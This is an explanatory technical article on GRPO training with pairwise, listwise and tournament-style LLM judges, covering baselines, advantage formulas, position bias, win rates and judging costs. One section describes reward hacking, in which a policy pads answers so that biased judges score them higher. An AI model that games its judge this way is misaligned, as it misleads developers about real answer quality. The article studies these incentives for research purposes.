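# Group-relative policy optimization with comparative judges and the incentives it creates

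## Group-relative training and judges that compare answers

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method used mainly to train large language models, but also image generators. The model produces a group of answers to each prompt, each answer is scored, and training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. When a program can check the result, such as the final number in a maths problem, that program provides the scores. No program can do this for a summary, a story or a piece of advice, so developers increasingly use a second language model, called a judge, to score them. Some judges score one answer at a time, while others compare two or more, so an answer's score can depend on which others it is compared with.

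### How a policy-gradient update works

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a distribution that depends on the prompt and the text so far. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these token probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, called a *policy* and written π. The model's parameters, often billions of numbers, determine the probabilities, and training changes the parameters.

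GRPO belongs to the policy-gradient family, whose oldest member is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. One step goes like this. The policy produces an answer y, and y receives a reward r(y). The training program then computes ∇ log π(y), the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make y more likely, and moves them along it by an amount proportional to the reward. A large reward means a large push towards y, and a negative reward means a push away from it. On average, over many samples, these pushes point in the direction that raises the expected reward:

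∇ E[r(y)] = E[ r(y) · ∇ log π(y) ]

The average update points in the right direction, but a single update can be badly wrong. Suppose a policy can give only two answers, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and one parameter controls the log-odds of A. Drawing A gives a direction of +0.2 for that parameter, and drawing B gives −0.8. If A earns a reward of 11 and B a reward of 10, a draw of A pushes the parameter by 11 × 0.2 = +2.2, and a draw of B pushes it by 10 × (−0.8) = −8. The average push is 0.8 × 2.2 − 0.2 × 8 = +0.16, so A, the better answer, gains in the long run. But one draw in five is B, and because B's reward is positive, that draw pushes the policy hard towards the worse answer.

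Subtracting 10 from both rewards changes the pushes to +0.2 and 0, but their average is still +0.16. The number subtracted is the *baseline*, and the remainder is the *advantage*, which determines how strongly training reinforces an answer (if positive) or suppresses it (if negative).

The average survives because probabilities always sum to one. Whatever makes some answers likelier makes others less likely, and the two effects cancel:

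E[∇ log π(y)] = Σ π(y) · ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

In the example, 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0. A baseline b therefore contributes −b times zero to the expected update, so a well-chosen b removes a great deal of noise without changing the expected update. Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that b may be random and may depend on the prompt, but given the prompt it must be independent of the answer from whose reward it is subtracted. Otherwise b cannot be factored out of the average, and the cancellation is no longer guaranteed.

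### The group as its own baseline

A good baseline is close to the policy's expected reward on the prompt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the usual method for language models, trains a second network, the value model, to predict that reward. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* to remove the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy and so uses a lot of memory and computation. The value model is also hard to train well, because it has to be accurate at every token, while the reward usually arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* instead samples 64 answers to each question and uses their average reward as the baseline.

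Write K for the number of answers in the group, r₁ to r_K for their rewards, m for the mean of those rewards and s for their standard deviation. The GRPO advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

and every token of the answer gets that same advantage. From PPO the method keeps a clipping rule, which limits how far one batch of answers can move the probabilities.

Two close relatives matter for what follows. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares each answer with the mean of its *groupmates*, the other K − 1 answers:

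Aᵢ = rᵢ − m₋ᵢ

where m₋ᵢ is the mean reward with answer i left out. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought it to the training of language models on human preferences, where they found that even plain REINFORCE-style updates beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. The other relative is Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, obtained by deleting the division:

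Aᵢ = rᵢ − m

Usage is loose, and some recent papers write "GRPO" for this undivided form.

To see how the three differ, suppose a policy writes a group of four replies to a customer whose parcel came late, and the replies score 9, 3, 3 and 1 out of 10. The mean is 16/4 = 4. The deviations are 5, −1, −1 and −3, and their squares add up to 36, so the standard deviation is √(36/4) = 3.

| Reply | Reward | Dr. GRPO | GRPO | RLOO |
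|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | +5 | +1.67 | 9 − 7/3 = +6.67 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | −0.33 | 3 − 13/3 = −1.33 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | −0.33 | 3 − 13/3 = −1.33 |
| 4 | 1 | −3 | −1.00 | 1 − 15/3 = −4.00 |

All three rules reinforce the first reply and suppress the rest. The RLOO column is the Dr. GRPO column times 4/3 because the group mean includes the answer's own reward with weight 1/K, so rᵢ − m always equals (K − 1)/K times rᵢ − m₋ᵢ. Strictly speaking, including that reward breaks the independence condition. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, compares this to being graded on a curve that includes one's own score. But the only effect is a constant factor, which the learning rate can offset, so Han and Hu treat Dr. GRPO and RLOO as the same algorithm in practice.

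Dividing by s biases the estimate, because s also depends on the answer's own reward and no constant factor corrects for it, as the definitions in *ViRA* (2026) make explicit. If the gaps between the four replies' scores shrink tenfold, to scores of 4.5, 3.9, 3.9 and 3.7, the Dr. GRPO advantages also shrink tenfold, but the GRPO advantages don't change. Liu and colleagues call the result a difficulty bias. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, questions that the policy nearly always or nearly never gets right have a small s, so they weigh more in training. Under GRPO, a correct answer receives an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only correct one in eight, and 1 if four of the eight are correct. Without the division, these advantages would be 0.875 and 0.5.

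The original GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a longer wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model on competition mathematics without either normalization, its wrong answers were substantially shorter than under GRPO.

If all K rewards are equal, every deviation is zero and the group provides no training signal. The GRPO formula then gives 0/0, which *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) sets to zero. The same paper rewrites the Dr. GRPO advantage as the sum of the differences between the answer's reward and each of the other rewards in its group, divided by K. For the first reply, that is (6 + 6 + 8)/4 = 5. So the training rule compares scores with one another even when a calculator produced them.

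### What the baseline argument takes for granted

An answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group. If the first reply in the example, which scored 9, is replaced with one that scores 1, the group's scores become 1, 3, 3, 1, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The GRPO advantage of replies 2 and 3 rises from −0.33 to +1, so training would now reinforce the same two replies it previously suppressed.

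This is only noise when the baseline is the plain group mean. The other replies in the group are sampled independently from the same policy, so reply 2 had no influence on them. Their rewards are therefore a valid baseline for reply 2, and the random variation in those rewards averages out over many groups.

The argument assumes that the reward of each answer depends on that answer alone. Otherwise, the groupmates' rewards could depend on reply 2 even though the groupmates themselves are independent of it. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) include this condition when they state the classical justification in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. A program that checks a final number meets the condition because it returns the same verdict on an answer whatever else the policy wrote. In the example, too, replies 2 and 3 kept their score of 3 when the first reply changed,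 and only the baseline moved.

### Judging answers singly, in pairs and in lists

Language models became common as judges because human judges are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences on open-ended questions more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Whether the premise holds for such a judge depends on the text it is given.

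A *pointwise* judge sees one answer and scores it. For the late parcel, a minimal prompt would be: "Here are a customer's complaint and a reply. Rate the reply from 1 to 10." If the judge gets nothing else to read, the reward depends only on the answer, apart from any randomness in the judge, and the premise holds.

A *comparative* judge can be pairwise or listwise. A *pairwise* judge sees two answers and picks the better one or scores both. Its prompt might be "Here are a customer's complaint and two replies, A and B. Which reply is better? Answer A or B." A *listwise* judge sees three or more answers in a single message and ranks them, scores them or names a winner. Its prompt might be "Here are a customer's complaint and four replies, numbered 1 to 4. Rank them from best to worst."

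Zheng and colleagues note that grading answers singly may miss subtle differences, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than relative verdicts when the judge model changes. Missing subtle differences is a worse problem in group-relative training than in ordinary evaluation. If a policy already writes decent replies, the judge may give all four replies in a group an 8, which makes every advantage zero. A judge that must choose between two replies will always produce some difference for training to use, though that difference may not be real. Comparison also suits the usual training data. Shao and colleagues saw GRPO as a natural match for reward models (networks trained to predict human preferences) because these models typically learn from comparisons between answers to the same question.

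The number of calls needed to compare every pair grows quickly with group size. A group of 8 needs 8 pointwise calls but 28 pairwise ones, and a group of 64 needs 2,016 pairwise calls. A listwise judge can compare the whole group in one call, but the message is long.

A judge's scores and its pairwise verdicts can disagree. According to the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4 but not prefer the first when it compares the two directly. Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Then no single quality score per answer could reproduce the verdicts, and it is unclear what "the best reply" in the group would mean.

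### Two ways for a judge to go wrong

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the message. The standard test is to show the judge the same pair in both orders and count how often it picks the same slot both times, and so prefers a different answer each time. Zheng and colleagues ran this test on pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%, since it chose the first answer three times out of four. They call the test hard because the two answers were so alike, but a GRPO group also consists of answers from one model to one prompt.

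Newer judges still show position bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, with no option to declare a tie. Swapping the order flipped the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, with GPT-OSS-120b the lowest and DeepSeek-V3.1 the highest. A judge that chose at random on every call would flip in 50%. On long answers, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports a rate of 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on one of two datasets. The rates vary a lot between models and tasks, so no single figure applies to all judges. Listwise judging has the same weakness. In experiments on ranking recommendations, *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) reports that the order of the candidates can change their scores, the implied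 preferences between pairs and the final ranking.

Zheng and colleagues suggest two remedies for position bias. The first is to have the judge compare the answers in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree, which doubles the number of judge calls. The second is to shuffle the order at random and average over many comparisons. Shuffling keeps any one answer from benefiting systematically from its position, but it doesn't make the judge's verdicts more informative. If a judge always picks the first answer, shuffling makes its rewards purely random.

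*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing the task better. A policy can more easily exploit a judge's biases about the text than its position bias, because the policy writes the text but does not choose the order in which answers are shown. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 add a reworded copy of the list before the original, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version better in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. A policy trained against GPT-3.5 or Claude-v1 would therefore have an incentive to pad its answers.

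The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, and Shao and colleagues included one in the GRPO objective. Liu and colleagues left it out, arguing that a rule-based checker, unlike a learned reward model, does not become less accurate as the policy's answers change. That argument does not extend to a judge model, which may become less accurate as the answers change.

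Both pointwise and comparative judges can score padded answers too highly, but comparison also makes the answers' scores depend on each other. Suppose that one of the four replies to the customer gets better while the other three stay the same. A pointwise judge raises only that reply's score, while a pairwise judge may also lower the other three, because they now lose a comparison that they used to win. A baseline made from those three rewards is then no longer independent of the improved reply, and Gao and colleagues prove that subtracting such a baseline can change what the policy is training towards. The policy might still learn to write better replies, or it might learn only to beat its own other samples.

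## How comparisons are turned into rewards

### Why separate scores stop separating answers

As a policy improves, the answers in a group become more alike, and a judge that scores them one at a time gives them nearly the same score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *ArenaRL*, for the training of agents, language models that use tools such as web or map search over many steps. The scores within a group fell within a narrow band, for instance 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. To see how much of this spread reflected real differences between answers, they tested the group of answers to one example query. The judge scored each answer once to measure the spread between answers, then scored every answer repeatedly to measure how much the score of an unchanged answer varies. Zhang and colleagues call the two spreads comparable but give no figures.

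That leaves little room for real differences in quality, because scores from a single round already include the judge's noise. If noise and quality vary independently, their variances add. For example, if the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.040 and the noise alone has one of 0.035, the real differences have a standard deviation of only √(0.040² − 0.035²) ≈ 0.019 and make up less than a quarter of the variance. The measurement is weak evidence because it covers only one query. It was also made only with separate scoring, so it doesn't show that the same judge is less noisy when it makes comparisons.

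Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of a much larger model, with 501 billion parameters. When a judge scored answers to open-ended questions one at a time, the scores in each group filled only about a quarter of the reward range. Reflection also tried preference logits, which express a judge's preference between two answers as a continuous number. These had the opposite problem, giving almost the full reward for a tiny or nonexistent difference in quality. The company settled on having the judge compare each answer with a fixed outside answer and choose one of five verdicts, from "strongly disfavored" to "strongly favored".

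The original GRPO formula makes bunched scores a bigger problem, because dividing by the standard deviation s turns small gaps into full-size advantages. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training image generators, calls this an "illusory advantage". If the gaps come from noise or a quirk of the reward model, the policy learns that instead. Dr. GRPO avoids the amplification, but a group with bunched scores then barely changes the policy.

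Averaging repeated scores can also reduce random noise, as comparison does. If a judge scores each answer seven times, averaging shrinks the noise by a factor of √7 ≈ 2.6. For a group of eight, that takes 56 calls with one answer each. Comparing all 28 pairs in the group also requires the judge to read 56 answers. So when a reward based on all pairs beats a single score per answer, some of the gain may come from the extra judging. Neither averaging nor asking the same judge about pairs would help against a persistent bias, such as favoring long answers.

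### Relative baselines, ranks and comparing judges

Papers use the word "relative" for three different things: a baseline taken from the group, a rank computed from separate scores, and a verdict from a judge that has read several answers. To see the difference, suppose the policy writes eight replies to the customer with the late parcel, and a pointwise judge scores them 9.0, 7.2, 7.1, 7.0, 6.9, 6.8, 6.7 and 5.3. One reply is clearly good, one is clearly bad, and the other six are nearly equal. The mean is 7.0 and the standard deviation is 0.94.

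In ordinary GRPO, only the baseline depends on the other replies. A rank transform changes the reward itself. The judge still reads one reply at a time, but the training program then sorts the scores and keeps only the order. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, give the best answer an advantage of +2, the worst −2, and space the rest evenly in between:

Aᵢ = 2 − 4(ρᵢ − 1)/(K − 1)

where ρᵢ is the rank of answer i, with 1 for the best. Because reward models learn from comparisons, they argue, the order of the scores deserves more trust than the distances.

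| Reply | Separate score | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | +2.13 | +2.00 |
| 2 | 7.2 | +0.21 | +1.43 |
| 3 | 7.1 | +0.11 | +0.86 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 0.00 | +0.29 |
| 5 | 6.9 | −0.11 | −0.29 |
| 6 | 6.8 | −0.21 | −0.86 |
| 7 | 6.7 | −0.32 | −1.43 |
| 8 | 5.3 | −1.81 | −2.00 |

Ranks protect training against an outlier score, but not against noise in closely bunched scores. If the reward model gave reply 1 a score of 90, the GRPO advantages of the other seven replies would be nearly identical, while the GOPO column would not change. But the six middle replies, 2 through 7, are all within half a point of each other. If the judge's noise is a few tenths of a point, their order is largely chance, and GOPO trains on that order with advantages from +1.43 to −1.43.

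A rank transform also makes an answer's reward depend on the other answers in its group, even though each judge sees only one answer at a time. If reply 4 improves slightly and now scores 7.15, reply 3 drops from third place to fourth without having changed.

Choi and colleagues also calculate that GOPO makes larger updates than GRPO. The expected squared length of the random part of the update is larger by a factor of 4(K + 1)/(3(K − 1)), which is 1.71 for a group of K = 8 answers. This is because GOPO's advantages for eight answers are 1.31 times those that GRPO would compute from the ranks, and 1.31² ≈ 1.71. Choi and colleagues connect the larger updates with a steeper drift away from the earlier policy. If GOPO learns faster than GRPO, it may be partly because its steps are larger, or because the drift penalty is smaller relative to its advantages.

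Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, use ranks in two ways. Where no checker exists, the reward runs evenly from 1 for the best answer to 0 for the worst:

rᵢ = (K − ρᵢ)/(K − 1)

For maths and logic problems, which a checker can mark as right or wrong, they add a bonus for rank to the checker's score cᵢ:

rᵢ = cᵢ + τ · tanh(K/ρᵢ − 1)

where τ sets the size of the bonus. The purpose is to get a signal from groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. In their training runs, the share of prompts with mixed results fell below 40% in the later stages. With eight distinct ranks, the bonus is 1.00, 1.00, 0.93, 0.76, 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 and 0 times τ, so it hardly separates the best answer from the second best.

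As a side effect of this bonus, the lowest-ranked answers in a group of eight correct ones would get negative advantages. Niu and colleagues therefore limit how negative a correct answer's advantage can be and how positive a wrong answer's can be. They also sort the answers before assigning ranks, putting correct answers before wrong ones and then shorter correct answers before longer ones, with length compared in coarse steps. The reward model's preference only breaks the remaining ties, so when two correct answers clearly differ in length, the shorter one ranks higher.

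### Win rates over all pairs

A comparative judge does the comparing itself, and the simplest way to use one is to ask about every pair. Wang and colleagues do this with groups of eight images. The reward of image i is its win rate, the share of its K − 1 comparisons that it wins:

wᵢ = (number of groupmates that i beats)/(K − 1)

GRPO then treats the win rates like any other rewards.

If a pairwise judge reads the eight replies to the customer and always prefers the lower-numbered reply in a pair, the win rates are 7/7, 6/7 and so on down to 0, with a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 0.327. The GRPO advantages are then GOPO's divided by 1.31, and run from +1.53 to −1.53 in equal steps. The 28 comparisons from a perfectly consistent judge therefore give only a ranking, and they are worth running only if that ranking is better than one obtained by sorting separate scores.

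When a judge is inconsistent, win rates keep some information that ranks discard. Suppose reply 2 beats reply 3, reply 3 beats reply 4, but reply 4 beats reply 2. All three have five wins out of seven and get the same reward, whereas a ranking would have to put one of them first. If the judge decides every comparison by a coin toss, win rates typically have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a consistent judge. Dr. GRPO would make smaller updates for such a group, but the original GRPO would scale the advantages back up to full size.

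Wang and colleagues see it as a strength that win rates spread out between 0 and 1, because dividing by a larger standard deviation s amplifies reward differences less. But the rates spread out because the judge must pick a winner in every pair. Even eight nearly identical images produce 28 pairs, each with a winner and a loser, so the group still affects training. If the images were scored separately and got equal scores, the group would drop out.

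If the judge declares no ties, every comparison produces exactly one win, so the win rates in a group always average 1/2. The average reward is therefore the same at the end of training as at the beginning, however much the policy has improved. Tournament rewards pose a similar problem. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) monitor them only to check that the computation runs normally, and measure progress by testing the model on a separate benchmark.

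*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy to judge its own answers. It samples four answers per prompt and collects four judgments on each of the six pairs, two in each order, so a group of four needs 24 judgments. A group of eight would need 112. An answer's reward is the number of judgments it wins divided by the total number in the group. Because each answer appears in only 12 of the 24 judgments, its reward is half its win rate and can't exceed 12/24, but GRPO's division by s removes that constant factor.

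Ou and colleagues call SERL's method "Copeland-style", after a voting rule that ranks candidates by how many head-to-head contests they win. Copeland's rule decides each pair by majority, whereas SERL counts individual judgments, so winning a pair three to one earns less than winning it four to nothing. Three answers that beat each other in a circle by equal margins end up tied, although Ou and colleagues write that the method resolves cycles and gives a clear final order.

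SERL also corrects for length. A judgment counts only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's, and the win is then worth the loser's length divided by the winner's. For example, a 100-word answer that beats a 110-word answer earns 1.1 wins. If an answer is much longer or shorter than every other answer in its group, none of its comparisons count, and it gets the same reward as an answer that lost every time. SERL trains the policy on its judgments too, giving +1 for a verdict that agrees with the group's overall ranking and −1 for one that contradicts it.

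### One random groupmate as the reference

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, get by with far fewer comparisons. Their method, bootstrapped relative policy optimization (BRPO), trains a model to write stories and other texts in four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of answers, 16 in their experiments.
2. The program picks one of them at random as the reference.
3. A pairwise judge compares every other answer with the reference and gives both a score from 0 to 10.
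4. An answer gets an advantage of +1 if its score is higher than the reference's in every vote, and −1 otherwise.

The method does not subtract a baseline or divide by a normalizing term. It needs K − 1 comparisons, or a multiple of that if the judge votes several times on each pair. Jia and colleagues first considered using the best answer from an earlier round as the reference, but the policy improved so quickly that this answer became too easy to beat.

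If reply 4 is the reference in the example, replies 1 to 3 get +1 and the others get −1, so reply 1 gets the same reward as reply 3 although it is much better. If reply 7 is the reference, replies 4, 5 and 6 switch from −1 to +1. These differences even out over many groups, so an answer's average advantage reflects its chance of beating a random answer from the policy, which the win rate also estimates. But in a group of eight, the win rate uses seven comparisons per answer, while BRPO uses one, and this difference matters when the judge is weak. Jia and colleagues' judge agreed with human preferences on only 57.5% of pairs in their test set of creative and cultural writing, and on 59.2% when they took a majority of eight votes.

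Jia and colleagues say that BRPO achieves "zero expectation" for the advantage and therefore needs no normalization. The argument works for pairs of different answers if the judge never declares a tie and always gives the same verdict on the same pair. Either answer in a pair is equally likely to be the reference, and swapping their roles turns a win into a loss, so +1 and −1 are equally likely.

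The rule itself does not treat wins and losses alike. Read literally, it gives the reference −1, because no answer can score higher than itself. That alone lowers the average advantage to −1/K, or −0.06 for a group of 16. A tie counts as −1 whichever of the two answers is the reference, and so does a split vote. If a share t of all pairs ends in a tie or a split vote, the average advantage is

−[1 + (K − 1)t]/K

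For a group of 16 with t = 0.2, this gives −0.25. If two votes on equally good texts were coin tosses, they would split half the time, and the average would be −0.53.

BRPO partly corrects this with a filter. It discards a group if the absolute value of its average advantage exceeds 0.6, because comparisons with an unusually strong or weak reference give little information about the other answers. With 16 answers and a judge that never ties, this removes the groups whose reference ranks 1st to 4th or 14th to 16th. Across the remaining groups, whose references rank 5th to 13th, the average advantage is exactly zero. A modest number of ties has little effect on this average after filtering. But if half the comparisons ended in ties or split votes, regardless of answer quality, the remaining groups would still average about −0.3.

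So the claim holds if the judge reliably picks a winner, but not if it often returns ties or split votes. Subtracting a constant from every advantage does not change the expected update, so this failure is less serious than it looks. It does add noise, because the update pushes the policy away from most of what it writes. Scoring the reference, ties and split votes as 0 would make the average zero by symmetry, before any filtering. Jia and colleagues leave open whether split votes should count as 0 or −1.

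### A greedy answer and a seeded knockout

Zhang and colleagues wanted a full ranking without comparing every pair, so they borrowed the format of a tennis tournament. One answer in each group comes from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, and the other K − 1 come from random sampling. The ranking then takes two phases.

In the seeding phase, the judge compares each sampled answer with the greedy one, the anchor, and scores both. The anchor's own score is its average over these K − 1 comparisons. Sorting the answers by score gives a provisional order. In the knockout phase, the best seed meets the worst, the second best meets the second worst, and so on, with the winner of each match advancing. An answer's final rank depends on how far it gets, and answers eliminated in the same round are ranked by their average scores from earlier matches. The best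 answer gets a reward of 1 and the worst 0, with the rest evenly spaced in between, and GRPO standardizes these rewards as usual.

Each of the two phases takes K − 1 comparisons, so a group of eight needs 14 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare all pairs. If the judge is consistent and the seeding is right, the eight replies finish in their true order and get the same advantages as they would from all-pairs win rates. The rewards are always the same eight numbers in some order, so the advantages are too. Eight equally good replies therefore get advantages ranging from +1.53 to −1.53, just as eight very different replies do.

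Seeding matters because a knockout ranks a good reply too low if it meets a better one early. With random pairings, the second-best of eight replies would have a 3/7 chance of landing in the same half of the draw as the best and missing the final. If the two met in the first round, the second-best could finish fifth at best. Its reward would fall from 0.86 to 0.43 and its advantage from +1.09 to −0.22, so training would make the second-best reply in the group less likely.

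Zhang and colleagues tried four alternatives with groups of eight:

- **All pairs:** they treat the resulting ranking as the standard for the others.
- **The anchor alone:** this stops after the seeding phase. It shows how clearly each answer beats the greedy one, but it can blur small differences between two sampled answers.
- **Double elimination:** an answer goes out after its second defeat. The pairings start at random, and the cost is about the same as for the seeded knockout.
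- **The Swiss system:** answers with the same record meet in each of about log₂ K rounds. Eight answers play three rounds of four matches, 12 in all.

They conclude that the seeded knockout ranks almost as accurately as comparing all pairs. Their evidence is indirect, since it comes from models trained with the two methods, which had similar win rates on their travel-planning benchmark.

The greedy answer raises a small theoretical problem because it isn't random, and the policy-gradient formula averages over answers drawn at random from the policy. ArenaRL still ranks it and trains on it like the other seven, so the usual justification doesn't cover one answer in eight.

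*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a later method from some of the same researchers, keeps the seeded knockout and the rank-based reward. It also asks the judge to name the steps that decided each match. If an agent's answer ranks above the group average, those steps get extra credit, and steps named in later rounds get more because the answer was then facing stronger opponents.

### Repeated shuffled tournaments

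Yang and colleagues repeat the tournament instead of seeding it. They shuffle the K answers and divide them into small heats. The judge reads all answers in a heat and picks the winners, who each get a point and move on to the next round. The tournament ends when few enough answers remain, and a new one starts with all K answers reshuffled. After up to eight repeats, the program rescales the point totals so that the highest in the group is 1 and the lowest is 0. It then adds 1 to the score of each answer that follows the required format. Because GRPO standardizes rewards anyway, the rescaling only affects how much the tournament counts relative to the format.

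Two tournament designs were tested. In the first, each judge call compares two answers and advances one. This is an ordinary knockout, which takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 calls for a group of eight. In the second, each call compares four answers and advances two, and the tournament stops when two answers are left. That takes three calls for a group of eight, two in the first round and one in the second.

The two designs reward the same replies differently, even with a judge that always prefers the lower-numbered reply. In a random knockout, reply 1 always earns three points. Reply 2 has a 6/7 chance of winning its first match and a 4/7 chance of winning its first two, so it earns 1.43 points on average. Reply 3 averages 1.00 and reply 4 averages 0.69. Results averaged over many repeated knockouts would approach these values. The table compares the advantages GRPO would compute from them with those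 from all pairs and from BRPO.

| Reply | All pairs | BRPO, reply 4 as reference | Shuffled knockouts | Heats of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.53 | +1 | +2.32 | +1.62 |
| 2 | +1.09 | +1 | +0.61 | +1.62 |
| 3 | +0.65 | +1 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| 4 | +0.22 | −1 | −0.21 | −0.16 |
| 5 | −0.22 | −1 | −0.46 | −0.49 |
| 6 | −0.65 | −1 | −0.64 | −0.78 |
| 7 | −1.09 | −1 | −0.80 | −0.97 |
| 8 | −1.53 | −1 | −0.96 | −0.97 |

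The judge's preferences are identical in all four columns, so the differences come only from how each method counts wins. With all-pairs win rates, each step up the ranking adds the same amount of reward. Shuffled knockouts concentrate the reward on the winner, because only a strong reply plays enough matches to collect several points. Reply 4 gets a negative advantage under knockouts, although all pairs would reinforce it. With heats of four, replies 1 and 2 always tie, because two replies advance from every heat and no other reply in the group can knock out either of them, so more repeats would not separate them. Replies 7 and 8 also tie, because they never advance.

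With only one repeat, luck in the draw matters more. In a knockout of eight, four replies lose in the first round and score zero, including reply 2 if it meets reply 1 in that round.

### One ranking for the whole list

The formulas that turn separate scores into rewards also work for the ranks from a listwise judge. Niu and colleagues trained such a judge, the Ranking Reward Model, from a 7-billion-parameter language model. The judge reads n answers together and outputs their order. When a group has more than n answers, they split its K answers into K/n subgroups and rank each subgroup separately.

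Splitting the replies into subgroups avoids long prompts but loses information. Suppose eight replies are numbered from best to worst, and the judge, which can read four at a time, gets 1 to 4 in one subgroup and 5 to 8 in the other. Reply 5 ranks first in its subgroup and reply 4 ranks last, although reply 4 is better. In maths problems, the sorting by correctness and length can put some of these replies in the right order, but two correct replies of similar length keep the ranks from their own subgroups, even if those subgroups differ a lot in quality.

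The distinction between a comparing judge and ranks from separate scores is also blurred here. To create training data for the ranking model, Niu and colleagues put correct answers above wrong ones, then usually ordered the answers within each class by the scores of an ordinary reward model, which reads one answer at a time. The ranking model therefore learned some of its preferences from separate scores, even though it reads several answers together.

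### What the comparisons cost

The number of judge calls depends on the group size and on how many times the judge repeats each comparison. The table counts one call per comparison, but ArenaRL judges each pair twice, once in each order. Its seeded knockout therefore takes 28 calls for a group of eight, twice the number in the table.

| Method | Judge calls | Group of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | K | 8 |
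| All pairs | K(K − 1)/2 | 28 |
| Random groupmate as reference | K − 1 | 7 |
| Seeded knockout | 2(K − 1) | 14 |
| Shuffled knockout, per repeat | K − 1 | 7 |
| Heats of four, per repeat | K/2 − 1 | 3 |
| One list | 1 | 1 |

The number of judge calls only roughly predicts training time. Yang and colleagues trained a model to write long research reports, using groups of eight. Separate scoring took 11.5 hours on average, and comparing all pairs took 88.6. A single shuffled knockout per group took 59.7 hours, even though it needs one call fewer than separate scoring. Four knockouts took 73.1 hours, with the same 28 calls as all pairs. The knockouts may have taken longer than separate scoring partly because the judge reads two long reports per comparison instead of one, and because a semi-final cannot start until the first round has finished. The length of the reports each trained policy writes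 could also matter.

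## Whether beating the other samples makes answers better

A simple argument suggests that win-rate rewards cannot improve a model's answers at all. It has four steps:

1. An answer's win rate depends on how it compares with its groupmates, so it does not measure how good the answer is in itself.
2. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the win rates in a group always average 1/2.
3. The policy's average reward therefore stays at 1/2, however good or bad its answers become.
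4. Training that cannot raise the average reward cannot make the answers better. It can only teach the policy to beat its other samples.

The first three steps are correct. The fourth does not follow, because the other samples change along with the policy. Players in a tennis league win half their matches on average every season, even if they all get better. Whether the answers improve depends mainly on whether the judge's preferences fit a single scale from worse to better.

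### Why the average never moves

The average stays at 1/2 even if the judge declares ties, as long as a tie counts as half a win for each side. The same is true of whole policies. If P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that the judge prefers an answer from policy π to one from policy π′, then P(π ≻ π′) + P(π′ ≻ π) = 1. This makes the comparison a constant-sum game, in which any policy matched against itself scores 1/2.

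All-pairs win rates always average 1/2 across the group, so subtracting the group mean as a baseline cannot bias the expected update. The leave-one-out baseline does depend on the answer, but using it only multiplies the Dr. GRPO advantage by the usual K/(K − 1). Gao and colleagues note that this factor amplifies a reward term that cannot change the group's average. If comparative rewards do not add up to a constant, subtracting the group mean is not guaranteed to leave the expected update unbiased.

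The reward curve therefore cannot show progress. The same is true of the tournament rewards that Yang and colleagues use, because the opponents change with every policy update. In one of their runs, with three shuffled knockouts per group, the model's score on a benchmark of research reports rose from 32.1 before training to 52.3 after 600 steps, then fell to 47.8 after 1,100, and a purely relative reward may not reflect either change.

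### What the update increases

An answer's win rate in its group estimates its chance of beating a fresh answer from the current policy:

w(y) = E[P(y ≻ y′)], with y′ drawn from π

On average, training reinforces answers with w(y) above 1/2 and suppresses the rest. This moves the policy π towards a higher value of the win-rate objective, P(π ≻ π_old), where π_old is a copy of the current policy that supplies the opponents and stays fixed during the step. The objective starts at 1/2 and rises as π wins more often against the copy. It returns to 1/2 at the next step, when the updated policy supplies the opponents.

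To follow many steps, it helps to use an idealized update that multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate:

π_new(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(η · w(y))

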